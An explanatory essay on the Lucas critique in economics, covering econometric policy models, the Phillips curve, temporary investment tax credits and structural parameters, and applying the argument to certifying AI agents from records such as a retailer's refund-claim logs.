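# The Lucas critique as a precedent for AI agents certified against historical behavior

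## Predicting the effect of a new rule from records made under an old one

The Lucas critique is an argument in economics about policy rules, the rules by which a government or central bank sets taxes, interest rates and its other instruments. Economists cannot use relations estimated under one rule to predict the effects of a new one, because people adjust to the rule they live under, which changes those relations. Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) against the statistical models that governments then used to compare economic policies. Companies face a similar problem with AI agents, software systems that take actions on someone's behalf. A company has to judge how an agent will perform once customers, suppliers and staff are dealing with it, but the available records usually describe how those people behaved before it arrived.

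Nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, the depository in Kentucky where the US government keeps much of its gold. A plot of robberies against yearly spending on guards would therefore be a flat line at zero. Guards would appear to make no difference, but the plot couldn't show whether the government could safely remove them, because they were there in every year it covers.

The line accurately describes the existing data. But robbers stay away because they expect to meet guards, and they would reconsider if the government dismissed the guards. More years of the same data would not help, and even data from unguarded nights might not. Suppose the guards had gone home on a few nights without anyone outside knowing. Those nights would also show no robberies, because robbers would still believe the vault was guarded, so the analyst could not treat them as evidence of what would happen once robbers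 knew it was unguarded. To forecast the effect of an announced policy of no guards, the analyst needs to know how much robbers want the gold, what they stand to lose by trying, and how they would rate their chances, none of which is in the table.

### Simulating a policy before adopting it

An econometric model is a set of equations with numbers, called parameters, that economists estimate from data. Many of the equations are behavioral relations, which describe what a group does in given circumstances, such as how much of their income households spend. If the estimated parameter in a spending equation is 0.7, households in the model spend 70 cents of each extra dollar, regardless of why they received it.

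Lucas wrote the general form like this:

y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t) )

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t (output, prices, employment and so on), x(t) is the set of variables determined outside the model, including tax rates and other policy instruments, θ is the set of parameters, and ε(t) represents random shocks. The economist chooses the form of F and estimates θ from past data. A policy is a list of present and future values for some of the x's. To compare two policies, the economist runs the equations forward with each list and compares the resulting inflation and unemployment. The comparison is meaningful only if θ stays the same when the policy changes.

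By the 1960s these models were large. A committee of the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) started one that the Brookings Institution took over in 1963, and according to the SSRC it inspired others at the US Department of Commerce and the Federal Reserve. *The Evolution of Macro Models at the Federal Reserve Board* (Brayton, Levin and colleagues, 1997) reports that some versions of the Brookings model had 200 or more behavioral equations. The Federal Reserve's own model, which its staff built with academics from 1966 and used from 1970, had about 60. Its builders took care to include many "levers" of monetary and fiscal policy but gave less attention to expectations. People in the model either extrapolated from the recent past or had no explicit expectations and only responded to past events after a delay. So households and firms in the model had no way to learn that the government had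 adopted a new rule.

Some of the relations in the first version of that model depended on a legal rule. Almost a third of its behavioral equations dealt with housing and mortgages, because lenders rationed mortgage credit when market interest rates rose. They did so partly because the law capped the interest they could pay depositors. The rationing ended when the caps disappeared around 1980, and Brayton and colleagues recount that the modelers replaced the whole mortgage sector with a single equation.

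The Federal Reserve wanted one model for both forecasting and comparing policies. *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling* (Backhouse and Cherrier, 2019) reports that Congress and economists of opposing schools were criticizing the board for making decisions without much analysis. The board's academic partners, Franco Modigliani and Albert Ando, wanted to settle a dispute with Milton Friedman about how much the money supply mattered. Backhouse and Cherrier also defend the modelers against the charge of naivety, arguing that they knew their equations did not follow neatly from theory and accepted this so that data could guide them.

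Lucas argued that forecasting and comparing policies are different skills, though they look the same. "No robbery next year" is an excellent forecast for Fort Knox, provided that the guards stay. Lucas did not object to using the models for short-term forecasting, and they have lasted in that role. *The History of Macroeconometric Modeling* points out that governments and central banks kept using large models after the critique. The Federal Reserve's main model since the mid-1990s has about 380 equations, according to the Richmond Fed's *Computer Models at the Fed*.

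The relation most in dispute was the Phillips curve. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study of British wages and unemployment from 1861 to 1957, in which wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. This was unremarkable as a description of those years, and Lucas noted that an American model from 1955 already contained a similar relation. It became contentious when economists treated it as a set of choices for policy. When they simulated a range of policies and plotted the average inflation and unemployment that each produced, the resulting "long-run Phillips curve" seemed to show that any government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation.

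Friedman and Edmund Phelps denied that higher inflation could raise employment in the long run. Once workers and firms expect 5% inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and 5% inflation then does nothing for employment. Most modelers disagreed until the early 1970s, Brayton and colleagues write, and the first working version of the Federal Reserve's model contained the long-run trade-off. Then inflation rose, the data began to favor Friedman and Phelps, and the modelers took the trade-off out. They had learned the policy's effect only after it had happened, which is much less useful than predicting it. Lucas judged that the estimated curves had roughly forecast the first phase of that inflation but missed the shift in the curve that followed.

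Lucas assumed rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts match the true probabilities implied by the model, including its policy rule. The Fort Knox example requires much less, since robbers only have to notice that the guards have gone. Critics nevertheless often treat rational expectations as the argument's weak point. The assumption lets an economist calculate how people will react to a new rule, provided that people understand the rule and the economist understands it the same way. If people are confused about the rule, they may still react, but nobody can predict how.

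### Approving an AI agent from old records

Economists and computer scientists use "agent" and "policy" differently. To an economist, an agent is any household or firm that makes choices, and a policy is something a government has. In machine learning, the agent is the software, and its policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. Here, that mapping is called a decision rule, whether it belongs to software, a household or a firm. "Policy rule" is used only for governments and central banks, and "AI agent" is written in full. An AI agent's counterparties are the people, firms and programs that deal with it and can react to it. A regime is a period or setting in which one policy rule, or one AI agent's decision rule, is in force and known.

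Suppose a retailer gets 100,000 claims a year for $30 refunds on damaged goods. Its staff ask every customer for a photograph and reject 2,000 claims as false. The retailer is considering an AI agent that would pay each claim immediately, without a photograph, and save $200,000 in staff time.

The easiest test to run is log replay. The retailer applies the new decision rule to last year's claims and scores the results, holding everyone else's recorded behavior fixed. In the replay, the AI agent pays the 2,000 false claims, which costs $60,000, and still produces a net gain of $140,000.

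Replay becomes difficult when the AI agent does something that staff never did. If it offers a customer half the money, for example, the log does not contain that customer's answer to the offer. Testers can instead fit a simulated customer to the recorded conversations, so that it accepts, argues or gives up about as often as real customers did, and have the AI agent deal with it thousands of times. They can also try to prove a bound. For example, if each claim has a 2% probability of being false, independently of the others, false claims will cost less than $65,000 in at least 99 years out of 100. A proof, bound or test result showing that an AI agent meets a requirement under stated assumptions becomes a certificate when someone relies on it to deploy the agent.

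The $65,000 is calculated correctly, but it depends on the 2% figure, which was recorded when customers knew they would have to send a photograph. That requirement deterred false claims, much as the guards were a deterrent. After deployment, some customers will discover that nobody asks for a photograph, and they may tell others. The AI agent costs more than it saves once false claims pass about 6,700 a year, and last year's log, however long and clean, provides almost no evidence about whether they will.

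The Lucas critique is closely related to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical measure stops being reliable once someone makes it a target. The critique applies even when no one has set a target, as with the retailer, which was not trying to steer the rate of false claims. It also explains why the old pattern breaks down, because people's best course of action depends on the rule they face.

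Old records may still work very well for an AI agent that waters a greenhouse, because tomatoes and weather form no expectations about it. Replayed logs become less useful the more an agent's counterparties stand to gain by reacting to it and the more easily they can find out how it behaves.

### Earlier statements of the argument

Economists worried about this problem long before 1976. In 1938 the League of Nations asked for comments on a statistical study of business cycles by the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch replied that year with a memorandum, *Autonomy of Economic Relations*, which praised the study as perhaps the most important advance in its field for years but denied that it tested any theory. Frisch complained that Tinbergen more or less took for granted that equations fitted to data were the same sort of thing as the relations of economic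 theory. He said the fitted equations might lack autonomy. A speaker quoted in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* explained autonomy as a feature, such as a parameter, that stays the same when other things change.

Frisch's compatriot Trygve Haavelmo adopted the idea and gave its best-known illustration in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (Haavelmo, 1944). He wrote that someone driving a car on a flat, dry road can measure very exactly how its top speed depends on the pressure on the gas pedal. The result is good enough for driving at a set speed, but it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as any part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold after such a change, so they have more autonomy.

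Haavelmo also worked through a case about policy. In a simplified economy, prices rise in proportion to the gap between investment and saving, I − S:

rate of change of prices = k (I − S)

The banks, to protect themselves, happen to follow a habit of raising their interest rate whenever the same gap is positive:

rate of change of the interest rate = c (I − S)

Both k and c are positive, so dividing one equation by the other shows that prices move in step with the interest rate, in the ratio k/c. In Haavelmo's model, a bank rate above the level that balances saving and investment makes prices fall. But an observer with good data would find the k/c relation holding perfectly and might conclude that raising interest rates pushes prices up. The relation held only because the banks kept to their habit, so it would be useless for judging any other interest policy. Haavelmo added that no formal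 method can identify which relations would survive a change in policy, and that doing so requires some knowledge of how the economy works.

Jacob Marschak explained in 1953 when a forecaster needs that kind of knowledge, and Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, restates his answer. If a government has tried a policy before, and analysts can adjust for other changes since, they can forecast its effect from what happened last time. They need only a reduced-form relation, which is a statistical relation between observed variables that does not separate people's aims and constraints from their expectations about policy. A sales tax that no one has ever levied has no such record. For that case, Marschak proposed estimating the demand and supply curves separately from past price movements, setting the gap between what buyers pay and what sellers receive equal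 to the tax, and solving for the new price. This works if buyers treat a dollar of tax like any other dollar of the price. Heckman sees no way to solve the problem from data if the proposal is to tax goods at random in an economy that has never known such uncertainty.

Such a forecast requires quantities that are supposed to stay the same when the policy rule changes, such as preferences and costs. Economists now call these structural parameters. Todd and Wolpin (2023) treat this invariance as the critical condition for evaluating any untried program, and cite both Marschak and Lucas for it. The retailer could skip estimating these parameters if it had once dropped the photograph for a year and told its customers, because that year's records would be more useful than most models.

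Lucas wrote his essay because economists were making a serious case for sustained inflation based entirely on simulations. He credited Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight with most of its content, and said that the founders of econometrics had already anticipated most of its criticisms. But his argument went further than Haavelmo's example of the banks. In that example, savers and firms respond to interest rates exactly as they always did, and the misleading relation fails only because the banks' habit was built into it. Lucas argued that the decision rules of households and firms would themselves change, because each rule includes a forecast of what the government will do.

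## How a change of policy alters the relations estimated from past data

Suppose a trucking company buys two fewer trucks for every cent of fuel tax that it expects to pay next year. It knows that the government usually takes back half of any increase within a year. So when the tax goes up by 10 cents, the company expects 5 of them to remain and buys 10 fewer trucks. An economist who compares fuel taxes with truck purchases will find that the company buys one fewer truck for each extra cent. This is correct, and more years of data would confirm it. But the estimate combines the company's response to the tax it expects, which is two trucks per cent, with the government's practice of keeping only half of each increase. If the government makes its next increase permanent and the company knows this, the company will buy two fewer trucks for each cent, and the economist's forecast will be half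 of the true effect.

In the model that Lucas criticized, y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t) ), the one truck would be part of θ, which economists held fixed while they varied the policy instruments x. Lucas objected that θ comes from people's decision rules, which are their best responses to a situation that includes the government's behavior.

Lucas added that people can't solve a decision problem in which future taxes are arbitrary. Nobody can work out how many trucks to buy if next year's tax might be anything. To derive a decision rule, an economist has to assume that people hold some view of the future. Keeping θ fixed across policies means assuming that people keep the same view even after the government changes the policy they have a view about.

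Lucas compared the true relation before a policy change with the true relation after it, so his argument applies even to an economist who has estimated θ perfectly. He set aside bad estimates from too little data or the wrong variables, which are the subject of most complaints about econometric models. His syllogism is that an econometric model consists of people's best decision rules, and those rules vary with the behavior of whatever people have to forecast, so any change in policy will systematically alter the model. The syllogism doesn't establish how much the model will change, which depends on the case. Lucas worked through examples on household spending, investment and inflation.

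Household spending was the easiest case, because economists already had a well-supported theory of it. Following Friedman, Lucas assumed that households spend a fixed share of their permanent income, which is roughly the steady income they could count on given what they expect to earn. They have to estimate it from past income, and Muth had worked out when the best estimate is an average that gives recent years more weight. Suppose the share is 90%, and that in an equation fitted to past data households spend 39 cents of an extra dollar in the year they get it, and more if the higher income lasts. The government then promises every household an extra $1,000 a year permanently. Households that believe the promise raise their spending by $900 at once. The equation predicts an increase of only about $390 in the first year, $590 in the second and $715 in the third, because its weights are based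 on ordinary rises in income, which might not last. This error fades with time, but Lucas showed that errors under other policies may not. If the supplement grows at a steady rate, the forecast can stay wrong in percentage terms forever. If the government makes incomes more erratic, households have reason to give less weight to any one year, and the weights in the equation are permanently out of date.

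### A tax credit that comes and goes

An investment tax credit lets a company subtract a percentage of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. According to *Investment Tax Credits* (Chirinko, 2000), Congress introduced the American credit in 1962 at 7%, suspended it in October 1966, restored it from March 1967, repealed it from April 1969 and brought it back in August 1971. It raised the rate to 10% in 1975 and abolished the credit in 1986. Several of these changes were meant to cool or stimulate the economy.

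Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated in 1967 how much investment such tax changes produce. Lucas considered their work the best of its kind, but their method treated every change as permanent. This is a serious problem for a credit meant to counter recessions, because the government wants firms to regard the credit as temporary and invest before it ends.

The calculation depends on what it costs a firm to use a machine for one year. In this example, the machine costs $1,000 and loses 15% of its value each year, and the firm needs a 14% return on its money. The example omits the tax on profits, which doesn't affect the comparison. Without a credit, the firm pays $1,000, which amounts to $1,140 a year later with the required return. The machine is then worth $850, so the year's use has cost the firm $290.

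With a permanent 7% credit, the firm pays $930, or $1,060.20 including the return. But next year's buyers can also get new machines at 7% off, so they will pay 7% less for a used one, which lowers the value of the firm's machine to $790.50. The year's use costs $269.70. The firm has gained $79.80 on the purchase and lost $59.50 on the resale value, which leaves a saving of only $20.30.

If everyone knows that the credit will be gone next year, the used machine keeps its full value of $850, because buyers will again pay full price for new ones. The year's use then costs $210.20, and the firm saves the full $79.80. It doesn't have to sell the machine to benefit, since owning it means not having to buy one at full price next year. This is why a temporary credit raises investment more than a permanent one of the same size.

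Expectations also matter in the years without a credit. Let q be the chance that an absent credit appears next year, and p the chance that a present one stays. If q is 1/5, a firm that buys at full price today runs a one-in-five risk of losing $59.50 in resale value. That adds $11.90 to the cost of the year's use and gives the firm a reason to wait. When the credit arrives, the cost therefore falls from $301.90 to $210.20. With r for the required return and d for the rate at which the machine loses value, the effect of switching the credit on, relative to one that firms believe permanent, is

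[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d)] / (r + d)

The size of the credit cancels out of the ratio. Lucas assumed that the capital stock firms want rises in proportion to the fall in cost and that firms adjust within a year, so the same ratio applies to the extra investment.

| What firms know about the credit | q | p | Year's use, credit absent | Year's use, credit present | Effect relative to a permanent credit |
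|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surprise, then permanent | 0 | 1 | $290.00 | $269.70 | 1 |
| A surprise, gone after a year | 0 | 0 | $290.00 | $210.20 | 3.9 |
| Away for five years on average, then back for one | 1/5 | 0 | $301.90 | $210.20 | 4.5 |
| Every other year | 1 | 0 | $349.50 | $210.20 | 6.9 |

Lucas gave the 4.5 and rounded the 6.9 to 7. He noted that slower adjustment would probably make the ratio somewhat smaller, but still thought the credit might be several times as powerful as Hall and Jorgenson had estimated. This strengthened their conclusion that tax policy has a large effect on investment. The standard method understates the effect of policy in this example, although people sometimes take the critique to mean that policy doesn't work.

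Part of the extra investment may be purchases that firms would have made anyway. Chirinko considers it unclear whether a temporary credit raises total investment or only brings it forward. In Lucas's model, too, firms want less capital again as soon as the credit lapses. There is fairly strong evidence that firms shift the timing of their purchases. House and Shapiro's *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives* (2008) found that investment in qualifying equipment rose sharply under bonus depreciation, a temporary American tax break on new equipment. A long-lived machine earns most of its return in the distant future, so buying it a little earlier or later changes almost nothing except the price. But House and Shapiro put the effect on total US output at only about 0.1% to 0.2%.

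The ratio compares years with and without the credit in an economy where firms already know how it comes and goes. It does not measure what happens when a government that has never offered a credit starts offering one from time to time. In that case, firms would invest less in the years without it than they did before, because a year's use of a machine would cost them $301.90 instead of $290. Congress faced this problem when it dropped the credit in 1969. The Senate Finance Committee's *Act Temporarily Continuing Surcharge and Excises, Repealing Investment Credit, Etc* (1969) explained that the committee preferred repeal to another suspension because, during a suspension, firms not only lose an inducement to invest but also gain a reason to wait, since purchases they defer will qualify for the credit later. In the formula's terms, the committee wanted a lower q, but the credit was back 28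 months later.

It's hard to say what p and q were for the real credit, because by August 1971 firms had seen only two spells with it, of 57 and 25 months, and two without it, of 5 and 28. If they took the average spells as a guide, p and q would both be a little over 0.7. Whenever p equals q, today's credit doesn't help firms predict next year's, and the ratio is 3.9.

Official announcements weren't much help either. Under the bill described in the Senate Finance Committee's *Investment Credit and Accelerated Depreciation* (1966), the suspension was to run until the end of 1967. But Congress restored the credit from March of that year because, according to the committee's *Restoration of Investment Credit*, the economic pressures behind the suspension had eased. The 1975 increase was supposed to last two years, but Congress extended it and then made it permanent in 1979. Lucas thought that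 accurately assessing even the original credit would require working out what rule firms had believed in, and that this might be impossible for a policy so new. He was much more hopeful about stable tax rules that the government writes into law and firms understand.

### Inflation that people expect

For the Phillips curve, the standard method errs in the other direction and predicts a gain that doesn't exist. The curve is also the best-known example of the argument, and Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, calls it a classic case.

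Lucas imagined suppliers of a single good, scattered over many separate markets. Each supplier knows the price in its own market but not the general price level. If its price rises by 3%, demand may have shifted toward its market, in which case it should produce more. Or all prices may have risen by 3%, and then nothing has changed except the size of the numbers. The supplier cannot tell these apart, but it knows from experience how much prices usually vary for each reason. Call the variance of relative prices across markets τ², and the variance of the general price level around what people expected σ². The supplier's best guess is that a share w of any surprise in its own price reflects a change in its relative price:

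w = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

Suppose suppliers raise output by b percent for each percent by which they think their relative price has gone up. Across the whole economy the relative changes cancel out, which leaves

output above normal = w b × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

with both sides in percent. Let b be 1, let relative prices typically vary by 2 percentage points and let the general level typically differ from expectations by 1 point. Then w = 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8. Inflation has averaged 2%, and everyone expects 2%. In a year with 3% inflation, output is 0.8% above normal, and in a year with 1% it is 0.8% below. An economist who plots these years will get a straight line on which each extra point of inflation goes with 0.8% more output. As long as the government doesn't change its behavior, the line will go on fitting.

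Now the government uses the line to choose 7% inflation, hoping for 4% more output. If it tells nobody, it gets the 4% in the first year, because people still expect 2% inflation. Once they expect 7%, a year of 7% inflation no longer surprises them and output returns to normal. The line has the same slope, but it now crosses normal output at 7% inflation instead of 2%. The government could get another 4% only by surprising people with 12% inflation. On average, once people have adjusted their expectations, inflation is five points higher and there is no extra output.

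The slope can change as well. Suppose the government tries to make its policy unpredictable, and the general price level typically differs from expectations by 4 points. Then w = 4 / (16 + 4) = 0.2. Suppliers learn to attribute most price increases to general inflation, so a one-point surprise raises output by only 0.2%. A five-point surprise, which used to raise output by 4%, now raises it by 1%. The suppliers have the same costs and are just as willing to work more for a better price, so b and τ² have not changed.

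Modelers believed they had tested Friedman and Phelps's claim, and Lucas reported that simulations with most of the major models had rejected it. When an equation relates output to this year's inflation and last year's, modelers usually estimate the long-run effect by adding the two coefficients, so a sum above zero appears to show that permanently higher inflation raises output permanently.

Lucas showed that the coefficients on inflation can sum to more than zero even when permanently higher inflation does not raise output. Suppose people know that half of last year's inflation normally carries over into this year. If w b is 0.8, the fitted equation will have a constant and coefficients of 0.8 on this year's inflation and −0.4 on last year's. The coefficients sum to 0.4, so one more point of permanent inflation would seem to raise output by 0.4% forever. But if the government raised average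 inflation by a point and people knew it, the constant would fall by exactly 0.4, cancelling the apparent gain. The test reflects how inflation persisted under the old rule and contains no information about a new one.

Lucas had already looked for the change of slope in data from 18 countries, covering 1951 to 1967. *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* (1973) estimated how much a 1% increase in total money spending raised output in the same year. The estimate was 0.91% for the United States, where prices were stable, and 0.01% for Argentina, where spending and prices swung widely. Lucas wrote that the American trade-off looked favorable "as long as it remains unused."

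The difference is very large, but the evidence is weaker than a sample of 18 countries suggests. Only Argentina and Paraguay had volatile spending. The other sixteen had similar volatility to one another, yet their estimates ranged from 0.29 to 0.91, and Lucas conceded that the sample in effect provided two points. Argentina and Paraguay also had high average inflation, about 22% and 16% a year. Firms that revise their prices more often when inflation is high could produce the same pattern without mistaking general inflation for a change in relative prices.

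Uneasy Money's blog post *The Lucas Critique Revisited* makes a more basic objection. Lucas's example has only one good, and its suppliers can be wrong only about the general price level, so it excludes every other way an economy might go wrong. The post compares showing that inflation has no lasting effect there to drawing one equilateral triangle and concluding that all triangles have equal sides. This is a good objection to the claim that inflation can never raise output for long, but a weaker one to the critique. Modelers had inferred a permanent trade-off from a line that fitted well, and one economy in which the line fits well without such a trade-off is enough to show that the inference is unsafe.

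### Accurate forecasts from an unreliable guide to policy

If θ were fixed, the models' good short-term forecasts would be a good reason to trust their simulations of policy, and it was natural to treat them as one. Both the short-term forecasts and the long-term simulations would be reliable if θ were fixed, forecasters knew it accurately, and the random shocks were small.

But the forecasters did not behave as if θ were fixed. They had annual data going back to 1929 and rarely used any from before 1947, although under a fixed θ more data always helps, and extreme years such as those of the Depression help most. They re-estimated their equations often. When an equation had predicted too much for several quarters in a row, they lowered its constant by the average error. Lucas credited these adjustments with making the forecasts issued with one leading model, the Wharton model, more accurate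 than those its published equations produced.

He didn't blame them, because these are sensible things to do if θ drifts. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had proposed a method for that case, in which θ takes a small random step each period:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + random step

The best forecaster in such a world gives old data little weight and corrects for recent errors, much as the professionals were doing. Suppose households currently spend 70 cents of each extra dollar, and this figure typically moves by 1 cent a quarter. That drift will hardly affect next quarter's forecast. But random steps add up in proportion to the square root of their number, so after 100 quarters the figure will typically have moved by 10 cents, and the uncertainty grows without limit. A model can therefore produce excellent short-term forecasts and be worthless for comparing the effects of permanent policies. Lucas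 suspected that some of the drift came from people adapting their decision rules to changes in what they were trying to forecast. Those steps wouldn't be random, because a new policy would push them in a particular direction.

Lucas and Sargent, in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (1978), drew the same distinction in terms of reduced-form relations. These are sufficient for forecasting, which they called a sophisticated kind of extrapolation. To compare policies, an economist also has to know which parameters will stay the same when the policy changes, and how the others will move. Even accurate forecasts do not supply this knowledge. By 1978, some small models with rational expectations fitted past data about as well as the established Keynesian ones, so fit could not settle which kind of model to follow when they disagreed about whether a government could gain anything from inflation.

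Lucas and Sargent thought the 1970s had settled the question. Models of the late 1960s implied that the United States could sustain 4% unemployment with 4% inflation. Policy in the following decade was inflationary, and according to those models it should have produced the lowest average unemployment since the 1940s. Unemployment was instead the highest since the 1930s. This is strong evidence against the predicted trade-off but weaker evidence for Lucas's explanation of the failure, because other things also went wrong in the 1970s, and many Keynesians blamed those.

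Lucas did not think θ changes slowly enough for the models to remain safe to use for a year or so after a policy change. He gave the example of an income tax surcharge that the government openly describes as temporary. Households that expect their income to recover soon have little reason to cut spending, so they save less instead. The share of their after-tax income that they spend jumps immediately, and the forecast is wrong in the first quarter.

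The United States imposed such a surcharge in 1968. A year later, the Senate Finance Committee reported that consumers had at first saved less instead of cutting their spending, which delayed the effect. The committee also blamed loose monetary policy and maintained that the surcharge had eventually restrained spending, so the episode fits Lucas's account but doesn't prove it. Lucas also replied to the adviser that if a policy slowly worsens the relation between inflation and output, the later damage is still a result of the policy. An adviser who looks only a few quarters ahead leaves that damage out.

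### Writing the policy rule into the model

To replace the model with a fixed θ, Lucas proposed a pair of equations:

x(t) = G( y(t), λ, η(t) )

y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t) )

The first equation describes how the government sets its instruments x in response to the state of the economy y. The parameters λ describe its policy rule, and η(t) represents random departures from the rule. The second is the old model, except that θ now depends on λ. Adopting a new policy means changing λ, which changes both the taxes and interest rates that people face and how people respond to them. The older simulations included only the effect through x.

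For the trucking company, λ is the fraction of a tax increase that the government usually keeps, and θ(λ) is 2λ trucks per cent of tax. With the investment credit, λ consists of p and q, and θ is how strongly investment responds when the credit appears. In the inflation example, λ includes average inflation and its volatility, while θ is the position and slope of the fitted line. Each case also has quantities that the new rule leaves alone, such as the two trucks, the rate at which machines wear out, or b and τ². An economist who knows these structural parameters can calculate θ for a rule that no government has tried. (Estimating them is another matter.)

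Without them, the economist needs data from several regimes. A long period under one policy rule gives only one value of θ(λ), however precisely measured. The same θ, one truck for each one-cent change in the tax, would also fit a company that ignored the future and bought one truck fewer whenever the tax rose by a cent. That company and the forward-looking one would behave identically until the government changed its rule. The retailer's log of refund claims also comes from a single regime.

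People's response also depends on how the government carries out the change. If it makes a series of decisions without explaining any pattern, people will discover the new rule only gradually, and may at first see only more noise. Lucas thought that θ would then move in ways no economist could predict. If the government changes its rule openly, after a discussion that people have followed, economists have some hope of calculating the response.

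Lucas denied that people immediately see through every policy, and granted that a government can fool them for a time. But an economist would then have to know exactly how they were fooled to forecast their response, and there is no reason to expect the old equations to describe this correctly either. So a government that wants to make such forecasts has to take citizens, in Lucas's phrase, "into their confidence."

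Lucas knew of no theoretical argument that a fixed rule must produce better results than a capable official who decides case by case. He favored rules because nobody can check such an official's policy in advance, since people's responses depend on what they expect the official to do next. Lucas (1980), in *Rules, Discretion, and the Role of the Economic Advisor*, applied this argument to a conference session that asked what economic policy should have been in 1974 and 1975. He declined to answer. The question would make sense if households and firms had fixed decision rules, or if economists knew what people had expected in those years and how each alternative policy would have changed those expectations, but he believed neither. He wrote that economists can hope to assess beforehand only the effects of policies that follow fixed, well understood and relatively permanent rules.

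An announcement does not by itself create such a rule. In October 1966 a firm could read that the investment credit would return at the start of 1968, and an economist could have used that date to calculate how long the firm should put off its purchases. The credit came back nine months early.

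## Models built from preferences, technology and expectations

Lucas's critique meant that economists had to estimate θ(λ), the way the parameters describing people's behavior depend on the policy rule. Governments rarely change their policy rules, so economists could not just observe how people responded to each one. Instead, they set out to estimate structural parameters, which describe what people want and what they can do, and to use these to calculate how people would behave under each rule.

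Preferences include how willing households are to put off spending when interest rates rise, an example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2011* (2011). What people can do depends on technology, such as how much more a factory produces with one extra machine. A microfounded model derives aggregate behavior from the choices of households and firms with stated aims and constraints.

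### One firm under two subsidy rules

Suppose a government pays firms a subsidy for each solar panel they make, and varies the amount from year to year. Let x(t) be the number of dollars by which the subsidy in year t exceeds its usual level, and y(t) the number of machines a firm runs beyond its usual number. Machines last for years, so the firm considers future subsidies as well as the present one:

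y(t) = a × ( x(t) + b E[x(t+1)] + b² E[x(t+2)] + … )

E[x(t+1)] is the firm's forecast of next year's x. The parameter a is the number of machines the firm adds for an extra dollar this year, and b is the weight it gives to a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. If a is 1 and b is 0.95, the firm adds one machine for an extra dollar it knows will last only a year, and 20 machines for an extra dollar it expects to last forever.

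The government follows this policy rule:

x(t) = ρ x(t−1) + e(t)

It carries over a share ρ of last year's departure from the usual subsidy, and adds a change e(t) that nobody can predict. If ρ is 0.5, a firm that gets an extra dollar today expects an extra 50 cents next year, 25 cents the year after, and so on. Adding up these forecasts with their weights gives

y(t) = [ a / (1 − bρ) ] × x(t)

which comes to 1.90 machines for each extra dollar. An economist with a long record of subsidies and machines will find this number and see it confirmed every year.

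The government then raises ρ to 0.9 to withdraw extra support more slowly. Once the firm knows this, it adds 6.90 machines for each extra dollar. A forecast based on the old record would be little more than a quarter of the true effect, although a and b have not changed. In Lucas's notation ρ is λ, and 1.90 and 6.90 are two values of θ(λ).

An economist who knew a and b could have calculated the 6.90 in advance. But the old record shows only that a / (1 − 0.5b) is 1.90, and many pairs of numbers satisfy that:

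| a | b | Machines per extra dollar at ρ = 0.5 | Machines per extra dollar at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 0 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 1.43 | 0.50 | 1.90 | 2.60 |
| 1.14 | 0.80 | 1.90 | 4.08 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 6.90 |

A firm with b = 0 ignores the future, but as with the trucking company, its record under one rule looks the same as a forward-looking firm's. Econometricians call this the identification problem. Lucas and Sargent pointed out that, in general, infinitely many sets of structural parameters fit the same reduced-form relations, and an economist has to know a good deal about the parameters beforehand to choose among them.

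A record from a second regime solves the problem here. With 1.90 measured at ρ = 0.5 and 6.90 at ρ = 0.9, there are two equations for the two unknowns:

b = (6.90 − 1.90) / (0.9 × 6.90 − 0.5 × 1.90) = 0.95

a = 1.90 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.95) = 1.00

The economist can now predict the response to a rule that the government has never tried. At ρ = 0.7, the predicted response is 2.99 machines. Someone with the same two records but no theory might have drawn a straight line between them and predicted 4.40.

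The calculation assumes that a and b were the same in both regimes. Data from two regimes can't test this assumption, because two equations in two unknowns nearly always have a solution, but data from a third regime could. For example, if the government tried ρ = 0.7 and the firm added 4.40 machines per dollar, that would be evidence against the theory.

The two regimes also have to be quite different. If the government had moved ρ only from 0.5 to 0.55, the true response would have risen to 2.09. Suppose the economist had measured it as 2.00. This error of less than 5% would lower the estimate of b to about 0.65 and the forecast for ρ = 0.9 from 6.9 machines to 3.1.

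Beyer and Farmer (2003), in *Identifying the Monetary Transmission Mechanism using Structural Breaks*, applied this idea to American monetary policy. They needed dates when economists could credibly attribute a change in the data to the policy rule alone, and gave the example of 1979, when Paul Volcker replaced G. William Miller as chairman of the Federal Reserve. In their model, unemployment and inflation both respond to the interest rate and also affect each other. They showed that economists can use a change in the interest rate rule to work out the total response of each, but not how much of the movement in inflation came through unemployment. A central bank can choose a good rule without knowing this, but an economist needs to know it to decide between theories of inflation.

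### The same parameter in two equations

In the subsidy example, ρ appears in both the government's equation and the firm's. Economists call this a cross-equation restriction, because the theory ties the numbers in one equation to those in another. *Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models* (Hansen, 2013) explains that such restrictions arise because people look ahead, so the parameters that describe how outside influences develop must also appear in people's decision rules. The older models had no such link, and Lucas and Sargent considered this an important reason the models failed after policy changes.

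Hansen and Sargent (1979), in *Formulating and Estimating Dynamic Linear Rational Expectations Models*, derived a convenient formula for these restrictions. The formula makes it possible to calculate the firm's response under more complicated policy rules, and sometimes to find b without a second regime. Suppose the government also takes account of the subsidy two years ago:

x(t) = 0.5 x(t−1) + 0.2 x(t−2) + e(t)

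With a = 1 and b = 0.95, the firm's decision rule becomes

y(t) = 2.90 x(t) + 0.55 x(t−1)

Last year's subsidy is worth nothing to the firm today and appears in the equation only because it helps to forecast next year's subsidy. According to the theory, the second coefficient divided by the first must equal b times the 0.2 in the government's rule. The ratio is 0.19, so b is 0.95.

This works only if the theory is right about why last year's subsidy matters. Another economist could propose that the firm never looks ahead but takes time to install machines, so part of its response to each subsidy comes a year late. With coefficients of 2.90 and 0.55, that explanation fits the record just as well.

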